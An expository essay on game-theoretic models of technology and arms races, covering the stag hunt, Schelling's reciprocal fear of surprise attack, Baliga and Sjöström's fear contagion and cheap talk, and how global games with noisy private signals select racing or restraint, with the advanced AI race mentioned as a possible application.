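# Global games, noisy signals and fear-driven escalation in technology races

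## Racing and restraint as two stable outcomes

A technology race is a contest in which states try to develop a powerful technology before their rivals do. Some races start because at least one side badly wants to win, but a race can also start when neither side wants one. Two governments may each prefer to develop a dangerous technology slowly if the other does the same, yet both go as fast as they can because neither trusts the other to hold back. Strategists have worried about this pattern since the early nuclear age. Economists later gave it a precise form with the theory of global games, which studies how people act when each sees the same situation a little differently. The race to build advanced artificial intelligence is the obvious current candidate, though it may not have the payoffs the theory requires.

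Each state in the basic model chooses between holding development to an agreed or safer pace (restraint) and developing as fast as possible (racing).

The model is the assurance game, better known as the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to arms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Each state most prefers that everybody disarms, followed by being armed while the others are not, then an arms competition, and lastly being disarmed among armed rivals.

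With that ranking, a state does best to match its rival, whether the rival races or chooses restraint. The game therefore has two stable equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but Jervis offers some reasons why each might still expect the other to race. In the stag hunt, the other hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or may suspect that a third hunter is unreliable.

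The economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) gives payoffs for two similar games, a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each, while an aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 40 and leaves the other with 0. A player who is certain that the other will be friendly therefore does best to be friendly too. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual friendliness pays only 30 each and exploiting a friendly partner pays 50. A player now gains 20 by switching from friendly to aggressive whatever the partner does, so trust does not help in a single round.

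The other closely related game is chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with the ranking of the two worst outcomes reversed, so that colliding is worse than swerving while the other driver goes straight. A technology race would be a game of chicken if mutual racing were so disastrous that a state would rather fall behind. Each side would then want to do the opposite of what the other does, and a reputation for recklessness would be an asset.

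Officials have written down such rankings, though not always complete ones. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The author favoured building but never mentioned the case in which neither side built. Jervis points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis. It also makes it impossible to tell which game the two sides were playing. The game was a stag hunt if Britain preferred no railways to being the only builder, and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise. In a stag hunt, a credible Russian promise not to build would have been worth having.

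### The game in numbers

A very small version of the assurance game is enough for most of the theory. It comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) opens with the same game as an example about two investors, where "invest" corresponds to restraint in the table.

| | Rival chooses restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
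| Payoff from restraint | θ | θ − 1 |
| Payoff from racing | 0 | 0 |

θ (theta) is the value of restraint relative to racing. It rises when haste looks more dangerous and falls when news suggests that a lead would be decisive. The 1 is the damage that a rival's racing does to a state that has chosen restraint, and it is the unit for everything else in the game.

The zeros for racing don't reflect that a state would surely rather race against a restrained rival than a fast one. Adding the same bonus to both payoffs in the left-hand column, where the rival is restrained, would include this preference without changing either state's behaviour, because a state's choice depends only on the difference between its two payoffs in each column. With the bonus and a θ between 0 and 1, the game has exactly the ranking that Jervis took from Rousseau.

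The same method converts payoffs from other people's models into values of θ. If G is what a state gains by choosing restraint over racing when its rival also chooses restraint, and L is what it loses by that choice when its rival races, then θ = G/(G + L). In the stag hunt that Myerson uses, G is 50 − 40 = 10 and L is 20 − 0 = 20, so θ is one third.

Jervis lists five conditions that favour cooperation. Four concern payoffs: larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting others, and higher costs when cooperation fails on both sides. Each of these raises G or lowers L, and so raises θ. The fifth, a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate, concerns belief and enters separately. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, which is L, contributes most to the problem, and his example is the American argument over a crash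 programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was so wide that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have held these views while agreeing about Soviet intentions, because a very large L is enough to make racing attractive even to someone who thinks the rival will probably hold back.

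How a state should act depends on where θ lies.

- If θ is below 0, restraint pays less than racing even when the rival chooses restraint. Racing is dominant, which means that it is best whatever the rival does.
- If θ is above 1, restraint pays more than racing even when the rival races. Restraint is dominant. A technology that mainly endangers whoever rushes it would be a case.
- If θ is between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on the rival, and mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

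Game theorists call the two outer ranges dominance regions. Their existence matters a good deal, although a pair of states may be far from both most of the time.

In the middle range, a state has to estimate the probability p that its rival will choose restraint. Restraint pays θ if the rival also chooses it and θ − 1 if the rival races, for an average of θ − (1 − p). Racing pays 0, so restraint is worth choosing only if p is at least 1 − θ. A state needs at least 10% confidence in its rival's restraint when θ is 0.9, 40% when θ is 0.6, and 90% when θ is 0.1, which is a high level of confidence between adversaries. In the stag hunt above, θ is one third, so each player must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hunt the stag.

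In a third equilibrium, exactly on the threshold, each state chooses at random, picking restraint with probability 1 − θ. This equilibrium is unstable because a slightly more trusting state would choose restraint with certainty, and a slightly less trusting one would race with certainty. The two stable outcomes are therefore those in which both states race or both show restraint.

### When the safer choice is to race

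A state with no idea what its rival will do might treat restraint and racing as equally likely. The risk-dominant choice is the one that is best under that assumption. This definition applies to symmetric games with two choices; the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea more generally. In the running example, restraint has an expected payoff of θ − 0.5 against a rival who is equally likely to do either, so restraint is risk-dominant when θ is above 0.5 and racing is risk-dominant when θ is below it.

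In his MIT lecture slides *Global Games*, Muhamet Yildiz connects this with the confidence threshold, the smallest probability a player must put on the other playing their part in an equilibrium before doing the same. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with a threshold below one half. The threshold is 1 − θ for mutual restraint and θ for mutual racing, so restraint is risk-dominant when θ is above one half and racing is risk-dominant when θ is below it.

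When θ is between 0 and 0.5, both states prefer mutual restraint, but racing is safer for a state that is unsure what its rival will do. At θ = 0.4, for example, each state would get 0.4 from mutual restraint and nothing from mutual racing, and both know it. Yet restraint loses 0.1 on average against a rival that is equally likely to race or hold back.

Risk dominance alone does not determine what players should choose. At θ = 0.4, racing is risk-dominant, but two states should still choose restraint if each is 90% sure the other will. Risk dominance matters because van Damme and Carlsson proved that players with slightly different private readings of the situation must choose the risk-dominant action as those differences shrink towards zero.

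### Who knows what

So far, both states have known θ exactly, each has known that the other knows it, each has known that the other knows this, and so on without end. A fact known in this way is common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who has. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone can now count on everyone else to know.

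Governments are often in the position of the silent students. Two intelligence services may each discover that a line of research has failed and keep it secret. Both governments now know that a decisive lead is further off than people feared, but neither can be sure the other knows, so neither can assume the other feels any safer. A joint announcement would change that, even if it contained no new facts.

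Models of this kind distinguish between private and public signals. A private signal is a reading of θ that only one side has, such as a spy's report or an unpublished result from its own laboratory. A public signal is a reading that both sides see and know the other sees, such as a product launch or a published test score. Either can be wrong. Morris and Shin write a private signal as the true θ plus a random error, or noise. The usual measure of the signal's quality is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error.

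A state with both kinds of signal should average them, weighting each in proportion to its precision (the inverse of the variance); lecture notes from Queen's University (2014) give the formula. Suppose public reports put θ at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the state's own analysts put it at 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so the precisions are 25 and 100. The analysts' figure therefore gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.6.

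To decide, the state needs both that estimate of θ and a judgment about whether its rival is at least 40% likely to choose restraint. It cannot see the estimate made by the rival's analysts, but it can be certain that the rival has read the public report.

### Racing, preempting and preventing

A state that races builds up its own capability and hurts its rival only by getting ahead, while a state that attacks aims to destroy or disable what the rival has. Racing and attacking are easily confused because fear can drive both, and because a state that is losing a race may start to consider attacking.

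*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND Corporation study, divides attacks made out of fear into preemptive and preventive ones. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. The standard case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state attacks preventively when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because the balance of strength is shifting toward the enemy. Examples are Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The study describes preemptive attacks as quite rare, and even a large military advantage does not guarantee one. In October 1973, for example, Israel decided against striking Egypt first because the political damage outweighed the gain.

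Much the same distinction applies to the motives for racing. A government may race because it believes its rival is racing now, or because a rival that is restrained today could have different leaders in ten years. In Jervis's view, international politics adds the second worry to the stag hunt, since no government can bind its successors. The running example includes only the first worry, because it has a single round and the rival has no later chance to change its mind.

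### Which outcome?

The usual defence of equilibrium as a prediction, as Myerson gives it, is that if everybody expected a non-equilibrium outcome, at least one player would want to act differently, so the expectation could not hold. This leaves one possible prediction when a game has a single equilibrium. The assurance game has two stable equilibria, and the argument supports both equally.

A state in the racing equilibrium cannot get out alone. Myerson imagines two islands whose people play his stag hunt every day. On one, everyone expects friendliness and gets 50, while on the other, everyone expects aggression and gets 20. The islanders are equally rational and play the same game, but anyone on the poorer island who acted friendly alone would cut his income from 20 to 0.

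Harsanyi and Selten hoped to find a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that payoffs were enough. He thought that anything in the players' history or surroundings that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and therefore to play it. This disagreement has practical consequences for a technology race. At θ = 0.6, two sensible states could keep to restraint for decades or race for decades, even though the technology is the same in both cases. Which outcome occurs, and how small a change in what the states know would move them from one to the other?

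## How fear of a first move feeds on itself

A small change could tip two states from restraint into racing if each side's fear adds to the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined this idea for a nuclear first strike. He asked whether a small chance of attack on each side could grow into a large one through a "multiplier" effect, and whether this could happen to rational players who understood their predicament.

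The paper, which became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. Either man could fire in self-defence, even though the other would have fired only for the same reason.

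Schelling first thought of writing the fears as a series of probabilities: the chance that the rival really wants to attack, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because each term has to be guessed separately, and a player soon runs out of time or stamina for guessing. He needed a model in which a few starting numbers would determine the rest.

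### A known chance of attack

In Schelling's model, two sides each choose whether to attack, and their payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Schelling then gave each side a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, because its leader is irrational, it secretly prefers war, or someone launches its force by mistake. Both sides know both probabilities.

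Suppose the rival attacks in this way with probability P and otherwise holds back. Attacking yields 0.5 if the rival was going to hold back and 0 if it was going to attack, an average of 0.5(1 − P). Waiting yields 1 if the rival holds back and −0.5 if it attacks, an average of (1 − P) − 0.5P. Waiting is better whenever P is below one half. At P = 0.2, for instance, waiting yields an average of 0.7 and attacking yields 0.4.

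There is no multiplier here. A state that faces a 20% risk waits, and its rival can predict this, so the rival has no reason to fear an attack driven by the state's own fear. If the risk from either side rises above 50%, the threatened state attacks, and the other foresees this and attacks too. The chance of attack therefore either stays where it started or jumps to 100%.

Schelling got the same result when the players moved in turn. The chances that the rival will attack irrationally on a later turn add up, so in a long enough game the first player may decide to attack at once. If the first player doesn't, neither player ever attacks by choice. When the same total risk is spread over more turns, the number of turns makes no difference. Schelling interpreted each turn as one more cycle of "he thinks I think", so on his interpretation the extra cycles alone give the players no further reason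 to attack.

Oddly, a state in this model can gain from being bad at surprise attacks. Suppose the rival's risk of irrational attack is 60%. Attacking first then yields 0.2 and waiting yields 0.1, so the state attacks, and since the rival foresees this, both end up with 0. If the state could not achieve surprise, attacking would yield 0, so it would wait. The rival would know this and could wait too. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. He argues that if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

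### Nerves, votes and false alarms

The burglar story seems to have a multiplier because people become more likely to shoot as their fear grows, rather than shooting only once a calculation crosses a limit. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 10%, twice the starting level. If each man instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50%.

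This produces the effect Schelling wanted only because it leaves out decision-making. A rational player compares two options and picks one, so it is hard to see why bad news would make him somewhat more likely to attack. Schelling noticed that a group can behave this way even when its members do not. If the members of a council have different thresholds for voting to attack, and chance partly determines who turns up, then greater fear of the rival makes a majority for attack more likely.

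He found that unreliable warning systems can make fear feed on itself when a government acts as a single rational decision-maker. A system can miss a real attack by mistaking a bomber for a seagull, or report a false one by mistaking a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will require less evidence before it launches, and so becomes more likely to launch because of a false alarm. Its rival then faces a higher risk of accidental attack and has reason to make its own system more sensitive as well.

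In this multiplier, each government's adjustment to its system raises the risk of war and prompts the other to adjust in turn. Each adjustment is sensible, and neither government ever decides to start a war. Depending on how strongly each side responds, the risk either levels off or keeps growing. A more alert rival is harder to surprise, so launching at it by mistake has worse consequences. This can dampen the process and may outweigh the extra fear.

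Both sides would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive, but an agreement to do so is hard to check because no inspector can see the instruction about how long to wait for certainty. Nor could a court enforce the agreement after a nuclear war. Schelling therefore preferred changes that the other side could observe, such as forces with less capacity for surprise attack. The richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system.

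### When each side's costs are private

Schelling's rational players know exactly how likely the other is to attack for no good reason. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) removed this knowledge and showed that ordinary decisions could then multiply the fear of a first move, without nervous players or faulty radar.

Two states decide at the same time whether to arm, which in this model means to race. Each has its own cost of arming, c, which may include money, political trouble or the leader's scruples. Each knows its own cost but not its rival's, and the two costs are unrelated. The gain from being the only one armed, m, and the loss from being the only one unarmed, d, are common knowledge.

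| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from arming | m − c | −c |
| Payoff from not arming | 0 | −d |

Let q be the chance that the rival arms. Arming pays m(1 − q) − c on average and not arming pays −dq. Arming is at least as good when

c ≤ m + (d − m)q.

Each state therefore arms if its cost is at or below a cutoff. When d is larger than m, the cutoff rises with q, so fear of the rival makes a state more willing to arm. Whatever it expects, a state arms if its cost is below m and doesn't arm if its cost is above d. In the terms of the basic game, each state has its own private θ, equal to (c − m)/(d − m).

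Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.05 and d is 0.9. Only 5% of possible states would arm regardless. A state that knows this will arm if its cost is at most 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 0.0925. Then 9.25% of states arm, which raises the cutoff to about 0.129, and then to 0.159. The increases get smaller as the cutoff approaches one third, where the share of states that arm no longer pushes it higher. The chance that a state arms has risen from 5% to 33%, and two such states will both stay unarmed only 44% of the time.

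The same reasoning works starting from the most peaceful states. The 10% of states with costs above 0.9 never arm, so a rival is at most 90% likely to arm, and states with costs above 0.815 can also hold back. Repeating the argument lowers the cutoff to one third, the same value as before, so this game has a single equilibrium, unlike the assurance game with known payoffs.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives the share that arms in this case as m/(1 − d + m), for costs between 0 and 1 and d no greater than 1. Keeping m at 0.05 gives the following results.

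| Loss from being the only one unarmed (d) | Share of states that arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

Raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the share of states that arm, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 67. At d = 1, no state is certain to hold back against an armed rival, so the process continues until every state arms. Even if m falls to 0.01, so that only 1% of states are aggressive enough to arm regardless, the calculation still ends with every state arming, though it takes more steps.

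The general condition for a certain arms race uses F(c), the share of possible states whose cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every cost is below d and call the following the multiplier condition:

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

If a state with cost c expects every state with a lower cost to arm, it expects to lose F(c) × d by holding back, since it loses d with probability F(c). Arming costs it c. If the expected loss is at least as large as the cost for every type of state, any positive m, however small, makes each type arm in turn. In the only equilibrium, every state arms, although almost every pair of states would prefer that neither did.

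Evenly spread costs meet this condition, but it fails if low-cost states are rare enough. Suppose that d is 1 and nearly all states have costs around 0.6, with only 2% below 0.5. A state with a cost of 0.5 that fears those 2% faces an expected loss of 0.02, far less than the cost of arming, so the contagion stops there. When the condition fails and m is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which some states hold back, but there is also still one in which everyone arms.

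The arms race is certain only if each side has a small fear that its rival is aggressive and is very uncertain about the rival's cost of arming. If everyone knew one side's cost, the contagion could not take hold. With m at 0.05 and d at 1, a state whose cost was publicly known to be above 0.1 could hold back in equilibrium, and so could any rival with a cost above 0.05. Everyone arms when both costs are secret, so one side's openness could make a large difference, at least if the other side believes what it sees.

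The sign of d − m matters just as much. If the gain from being the only one armed is larger than the loss from being the only one unarmed, m exceeds d and the cutoff falls as the rival becomes more likely to arm. Arming then deters the rival from arming, as in the game of chicken. In *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who contrasts the First World War, an unwanted spiral of hostility, with the Second, a failure to deter Hitler's planned aggression. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model assumes a spiral, so it cannot show which description fits a given rivalry.

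### Spirals and trust

Jervis had described the spiral in the 1970s. In his security dilemma, the weapons a country buys for defence usually make other countries less safe. Before the First World War, Britain saw the German navy as a purely offensive weapon. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Baliga's lecture also covers the German side. Britain's navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whether or not Britain had built it for that purpose.

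Jervis put part of the blame on leaders who did not understand the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström agree that if both sides knew they were in a stag hunt, it would be unclear why rational players could not stay unarmed. They argue that leaders may fully understand the spiral and still arm because they do not know each other's costs.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd added a different kind of uncertainty in a 1997 model. His states are either greedy and want war, or security seekers and want peace. The contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model needs a chain of slightly more nervous states connecting the peaceful to the greedy, and Kydd's model has none. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. This is a serious objection to any claim that a tiny amount of doubt must lead to an arms race.

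Kydd's model also has several periods, so a state's early choices about arms can show which kind of state it is. In later work he showed that trustworthy states can set themselves apart by taking risks to reassure others, because they are more willing to take risks for peace. Rational states can therefore learn to trust as well as fear each other.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is greedy. It expects a security seeker to make a risky concession 60% of the time and a greedy state to make it 10% of the time. If the rival makes the concession, the chance that it is greedy falls to 4%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 36%, so a security seeker will look more dangerous than before in the 40% of cases where it doesn't make the concession.

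### When talk is enough

A risky concession requires a sacrifice, but an arms control treaty with no court to enforce it may be only cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. A simple argument suggests that cheap talk should be useless here. Whether or not a state plans to arm, it wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it should send the most reassuring message available. If every state sends the same message, nobody learns anything from it.

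Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this argument. Before choosing whether to arm, both states say "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time. The very tough states, which have the lowest costs, say Dove, and so do the normal states, which have the highest. The fairly tough states in between say Hawk.

- After two Doves, normal states hold back and very tough ones arm.
- After two Hawks, neither state arms.
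- After one Hawk and one Dove, both states arm.

Two threats lead to restraint because the states that would arm regardless all say Dove, so that they can catch a normal rival unarmed. A state that says Hawk therefore shows that it is not one of them. Saying Hawk also lets a state know for certain what its rival will do. Fairly tough states value this most, because they have the most to lose from guessing wrong. Normal states avoid saying Hawk because it would get them into too many arms races.

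The chain of fear also breaks when fairly tough states don't say Dove. A normal state that hears Dove may still be facing a very tough rival, but it can rule out the fairly tough ones, whose fear would have spread to it.

Suppose that costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that d is 1.2, so without talk everyone arms. If m is just over 0.009, one solution of Baliga and Sjöström's equations has 15% of states very tough, 5% fairly tough and 80% normal. With talk, two states then avoid an arms race about 64% of the time. If m is 0.05, the figure drops to about 43%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race goes to zero as m does, but judging by these figures, m has to be very small before talk is reliable. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and arm as before.

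Baliga and Sjöström match the three kinds of state to historical leaders. In 1912 Britain made a sincere dovish offer to Germany, and Churchill later proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race continued. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the categories but are weak evidence for the model, since anyone who knows how a negotiation ended can find a label for each leader.

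Talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström add that a large first-strike advantage can create one. They also think talk cannot solve the problem if a faulty warning system causes the fear, since a sincere promise does not prevent a false alarm.

### Talk that makes things worse

People other than the leaders can send messages too. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist who lives in country A, knows how its leader feels about conflict, and wants that leader to act aggressively. He can only make a public statement, and everyone knows what he wants. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada.

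Neither leader gains by being the only one to ignore the extremist. If country B's leader is going to react to the provocation, country A's leader has reason to prepare for that reaction, which makes B's reaction sensible. The extremist speaks up only when A's leader would otherwise stay peaceful but is nervous enough to change his mind. If A's leader was going to be aggressive anyway, a provocation would only make B more hostile.

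This makes the extremist's silence alarming as well, because it may mean that A's leader is so aggressive that he needs no encouragement. Baliga and Sjöström compare the extremist to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did not bark because it knew the intruder. When the extremist is silent, B becomes more wary, and so does A.

The arming example shows how large the effect can be. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, m at 0.05 and d at 0.9, each side arms in the absence of the extremist if its cost is at most one third. If he is present and both sides pay attention to him, a provocation raises the cutoffs to about 0.82 for A and 0.9 for B. If he stays silent, the cutoffs still rise to about 0.66 for A and 0.71 for B. Both countries are worse off than if he did not exist.

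All this depends on actions being strategic complements, meaning that a rival's aggression makes one's own more attractive. If they are strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken, a hawkish extremist has no influence but a pacifist does. A peace rally in A encourages B to be more aggressive, which makes A's leader back down. The hawkish extremist also needs to know his own leader well. If he guesses wrong, the leader may stay peaceful while the rival arms, the opposite of what he wanted.

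### Private reassurance and public failure

Leaders who want to calm a rival can speak publicly or use a back channel. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) compare the two in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, using a model that runs over many generations. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of another, and both choose peace or conflict. Each group is permanently either normal or bad. Bad groups always fight, while normal groups want peace if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it too.

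When a person grows old, he remembers only whether his opponent seemed peaceful when he was young, and this memory is sometimes wrong. Before the two act, he can send the younger person a private message of reassurance, at a cost. If the cost is too low, bad groups send the message too and it persuades nobody, and if it is too high, nobody sends it. At costs in between, there is an equilibrium in which normal people sometimes send the message if they remember an opponent who did not seem peaceful, and never if they remember one who did. Bad groups imitate them just often enough to leave the listener barely willing to cooperate.

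Private messages make conflict between two normal groups less likely to start, because they correct some of the false alarms, but they don't shorten a conflict that has already begun. Such a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If one perception in ten is wrong, it lasts ten meetings on average.

The results change if there is even a small chance that a message will leak, because later generations can then see a public record of whether an attempt at reconciliation worked. For some payoffs, one leaked success can lead everyone to expect peace from then on, and one leaked failure can lead everyone to expect conflict. Both equilibria can exist in the same situation. Even when neither outcome becomes permanent, leaked failures can make conflicts last longer.

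Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better than back channels when one visible success reliably earns the audience's lasting trust, and worse otherwise. Their model doesn't include a way for a government to find out in advance which kind of audience it has.

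## How slightly different private readings select one outcome

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the two states' costs are unrelated, so a state learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. Two governments studying the same technology, by contrast, will usually have similar estimates of θ, the value of restraint relative to racing, and both know this. If the estimates were identical and common knowledge, any θ between 0 and 1 would leave two stable outcomes. But van Damme and Carlsson proved that when the estimates contain small enough private errors, only one outcome survives at almost every value of θ.

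The name "global game" refers to the range of possible games from which chance draws the payoffs. Each player sees the draw with a little noise. The range includes games in which racing is dominant and games in which restraint is dominant. The proof starts from those two extremes and works inwards.

### Working in from both ends

In Morris and Shin's version, the errors in the two states' readings are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Before it gets its reading, each state has no reason to think one value of θ is more likely than another, so its best estimate of θ is simply its reading. That reading is also its best guess of the rival's reading, but this guess is less precise than its estimate of θ because the rival's reading contains an error too. If σ is 0.1, the gap between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

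A state's expected payoff from restraint is its reading of θ minus the probability that its rival races, and its payoff from racing is 0. A state whose reading is below 0 therefore races, whatever it expects its rival to do.

A state with a reading of 0.05 thinks mutual restraint is slightly better than mutual racing, but it also sees a 36% chance that the rival's reading is below 0 and the rival will race. Even if the rival chooses restraint at every reading above 0, the state's average payoff from restraint is 0.05 − 0.36, or −0.31, so it races. The same holds for every reading up to about 0.15, where the chance that the rival's reading is below 0 is also about 15% and the average payoff from restraint is therefore about 0.

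The rival can work this out, so each state now knows that the other races at any reading below 0.15. This makes holding back at a reading of 0.2 too dangerous as well, because there is a 36% chance that the rival's reading is below 0.15. The new limit is about 0.25, and the argument repeats from there.

The same reasoning works downwards from 1. A state that reads θ above 1 chooses restraint regardless of what the rival does. A state that reads 0.95 knows there is a 36% chance that the rival has read above 1 and will hold back. Even if the rival races at every reading below 1, restraint has an average payoff of 0.31. The table gives the limits when σ is 0.1.

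| Step | A state races if it reads below | A state chooses restraint if it reads above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both columns approach 0.5. To see why, suppose both states use the same cutoff, racing below it and choosing restraint above it, and one state's reading is exactly at the cutoff. It cannot tell from its reading whether its rival's is higher or lower, so it considers each equally likely. It therefore expects the rival to race with probability one half, which makes its expected payoff from restraint the cutoff minus 0.5. If the cutoff were 0.4, this state would lose 0.1 by choosing restraint, and a state with a slightly higher reading would also lose, so the cutoff would have to rise. If it were 0.6, the cutoff would have to fall. The state at the cutoff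 is indifferent between racing and restraint only when the cutoff is 0.5.

That last step does not depend on σ. Smaller errors make the two states less likely to end up on opposite sides of the cutoff, but the cutoff stays at 0.5, which is also where the risk-dominant choice changes from racing to restraint.

### A small difference with a large effect

Suppose σ is 0.001 and θ is 0.51. Both states will almost certainly get readings between 0.505 and 0.515, and both choose restraint. If θ is 0.49 instead, both race. Mutual restraint would have given them 0.49 each, only slightly less than the 0.51 in the first case, but by racing they each get 0.

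With noisier readings, the change is less abrupt. If σ is 0.01 and θ is 0.51, each state has a 16% chance of getting a reading below 0.5 and racing. Both choose restraint 71% of the time, and only one races 27% of the time.

At 0.49, both governments know that mutual restraint is better than mutual racing, and each knows that the other knows it, but they lack common knowledge. Suppose no error can exceed 0.01, so two readings are never more than 0.02 apart. A government that reads 0.49 must allow for a rival that reads 0.47. A rival with that reading would have to allow for 0.45, and so on. After 25 such steps, the imagined reading is below 0, where racing is dominant. Neither government thinks θ is near 0, but each must consider what the other thinks it might think, and this chain of reasoning ends with a government that would certainly race.

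So when θ is between 0 and 0.5, both states race only because neither can rely on the other. Myerson's stag hunt is in this range, with θ equal to one third. If his players had slightly different private readings of the payoffs, the theorem implies that they would reach the outcome of the poorer of his two islands.

Morris and Shin show that sharing private readings solves this problem only if a state that plans to race doesn't care what its rival does. Both states can then report honestly and choose restraint whenever their pooled estimate of θ is above 0. But a state that races would normally prefer a restrained rival, so it has a reason to misreport its reading, which is the usual problem with cheap talk. Partly informative reports may still help.

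### What the theorem assumes

The argument needs a dominance region at each end. If θ could be below 0 but never above 1, racing at every reading would be an equilibrium, because no state would hold back regardless of what others did, and so the argument could not start from the top. By the same reasoning, restraint at every reading would be an equilibrium if θ could be above 1 but never below 0.

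The dominance regions can be very unlikely as long as they are possible. This is the main difference from the contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a state fears aggressive rivals in proportion to how common they are, so the contagion can stop if there are too few of them. In a global game, a state that reads 0.3 worries about a rival that reads 0.28, which worries about one that reads 0.26, rather than about a rival that reads −0.1. Morris and Shin describe the result as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences and note that van Damme later linked it to Schelling's work on surprise attack. Schelling found no multiplier when both sides knew the risk of an irrational attack exactly, but small private errors about θ create one.

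The chain of reasoning also requires θ to vary continuously. If θ could only be −0.4 or 0.6, and both governments could always tell which, there would be no intermediate readings through which fear could spread from one value to the other, and both outcomes would again be possible at 0.6. Contagion does not arise in Kydd's model of greedy and peaceful states for a similar reason.

Racing and restraint must also be strategic complements. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* covers a class of games in which the opposite holds. One equilibrium still survives as private uncertainty vanishes, provided that the players' payoffs differ in a way that everyone knows. The players have different cutoffs, whose order depends on these payoff differences. If a race resembled chicken, such a theory would be about which side gives way, not whether both race.

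Finally, both players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each θ is, and these beliefs and the accuracy of both players' readings must be common knowledge. Morris and Shin admit that this is awkward, because the model was meant to avoid the unrealistic assumption that θ is common knowledge, but it assumes common knowledge of the distributions of θ and the errors instead. They defend the noise as a convenient way to generate complicated beliefs about beliefs, not as a literal account of how people learn.

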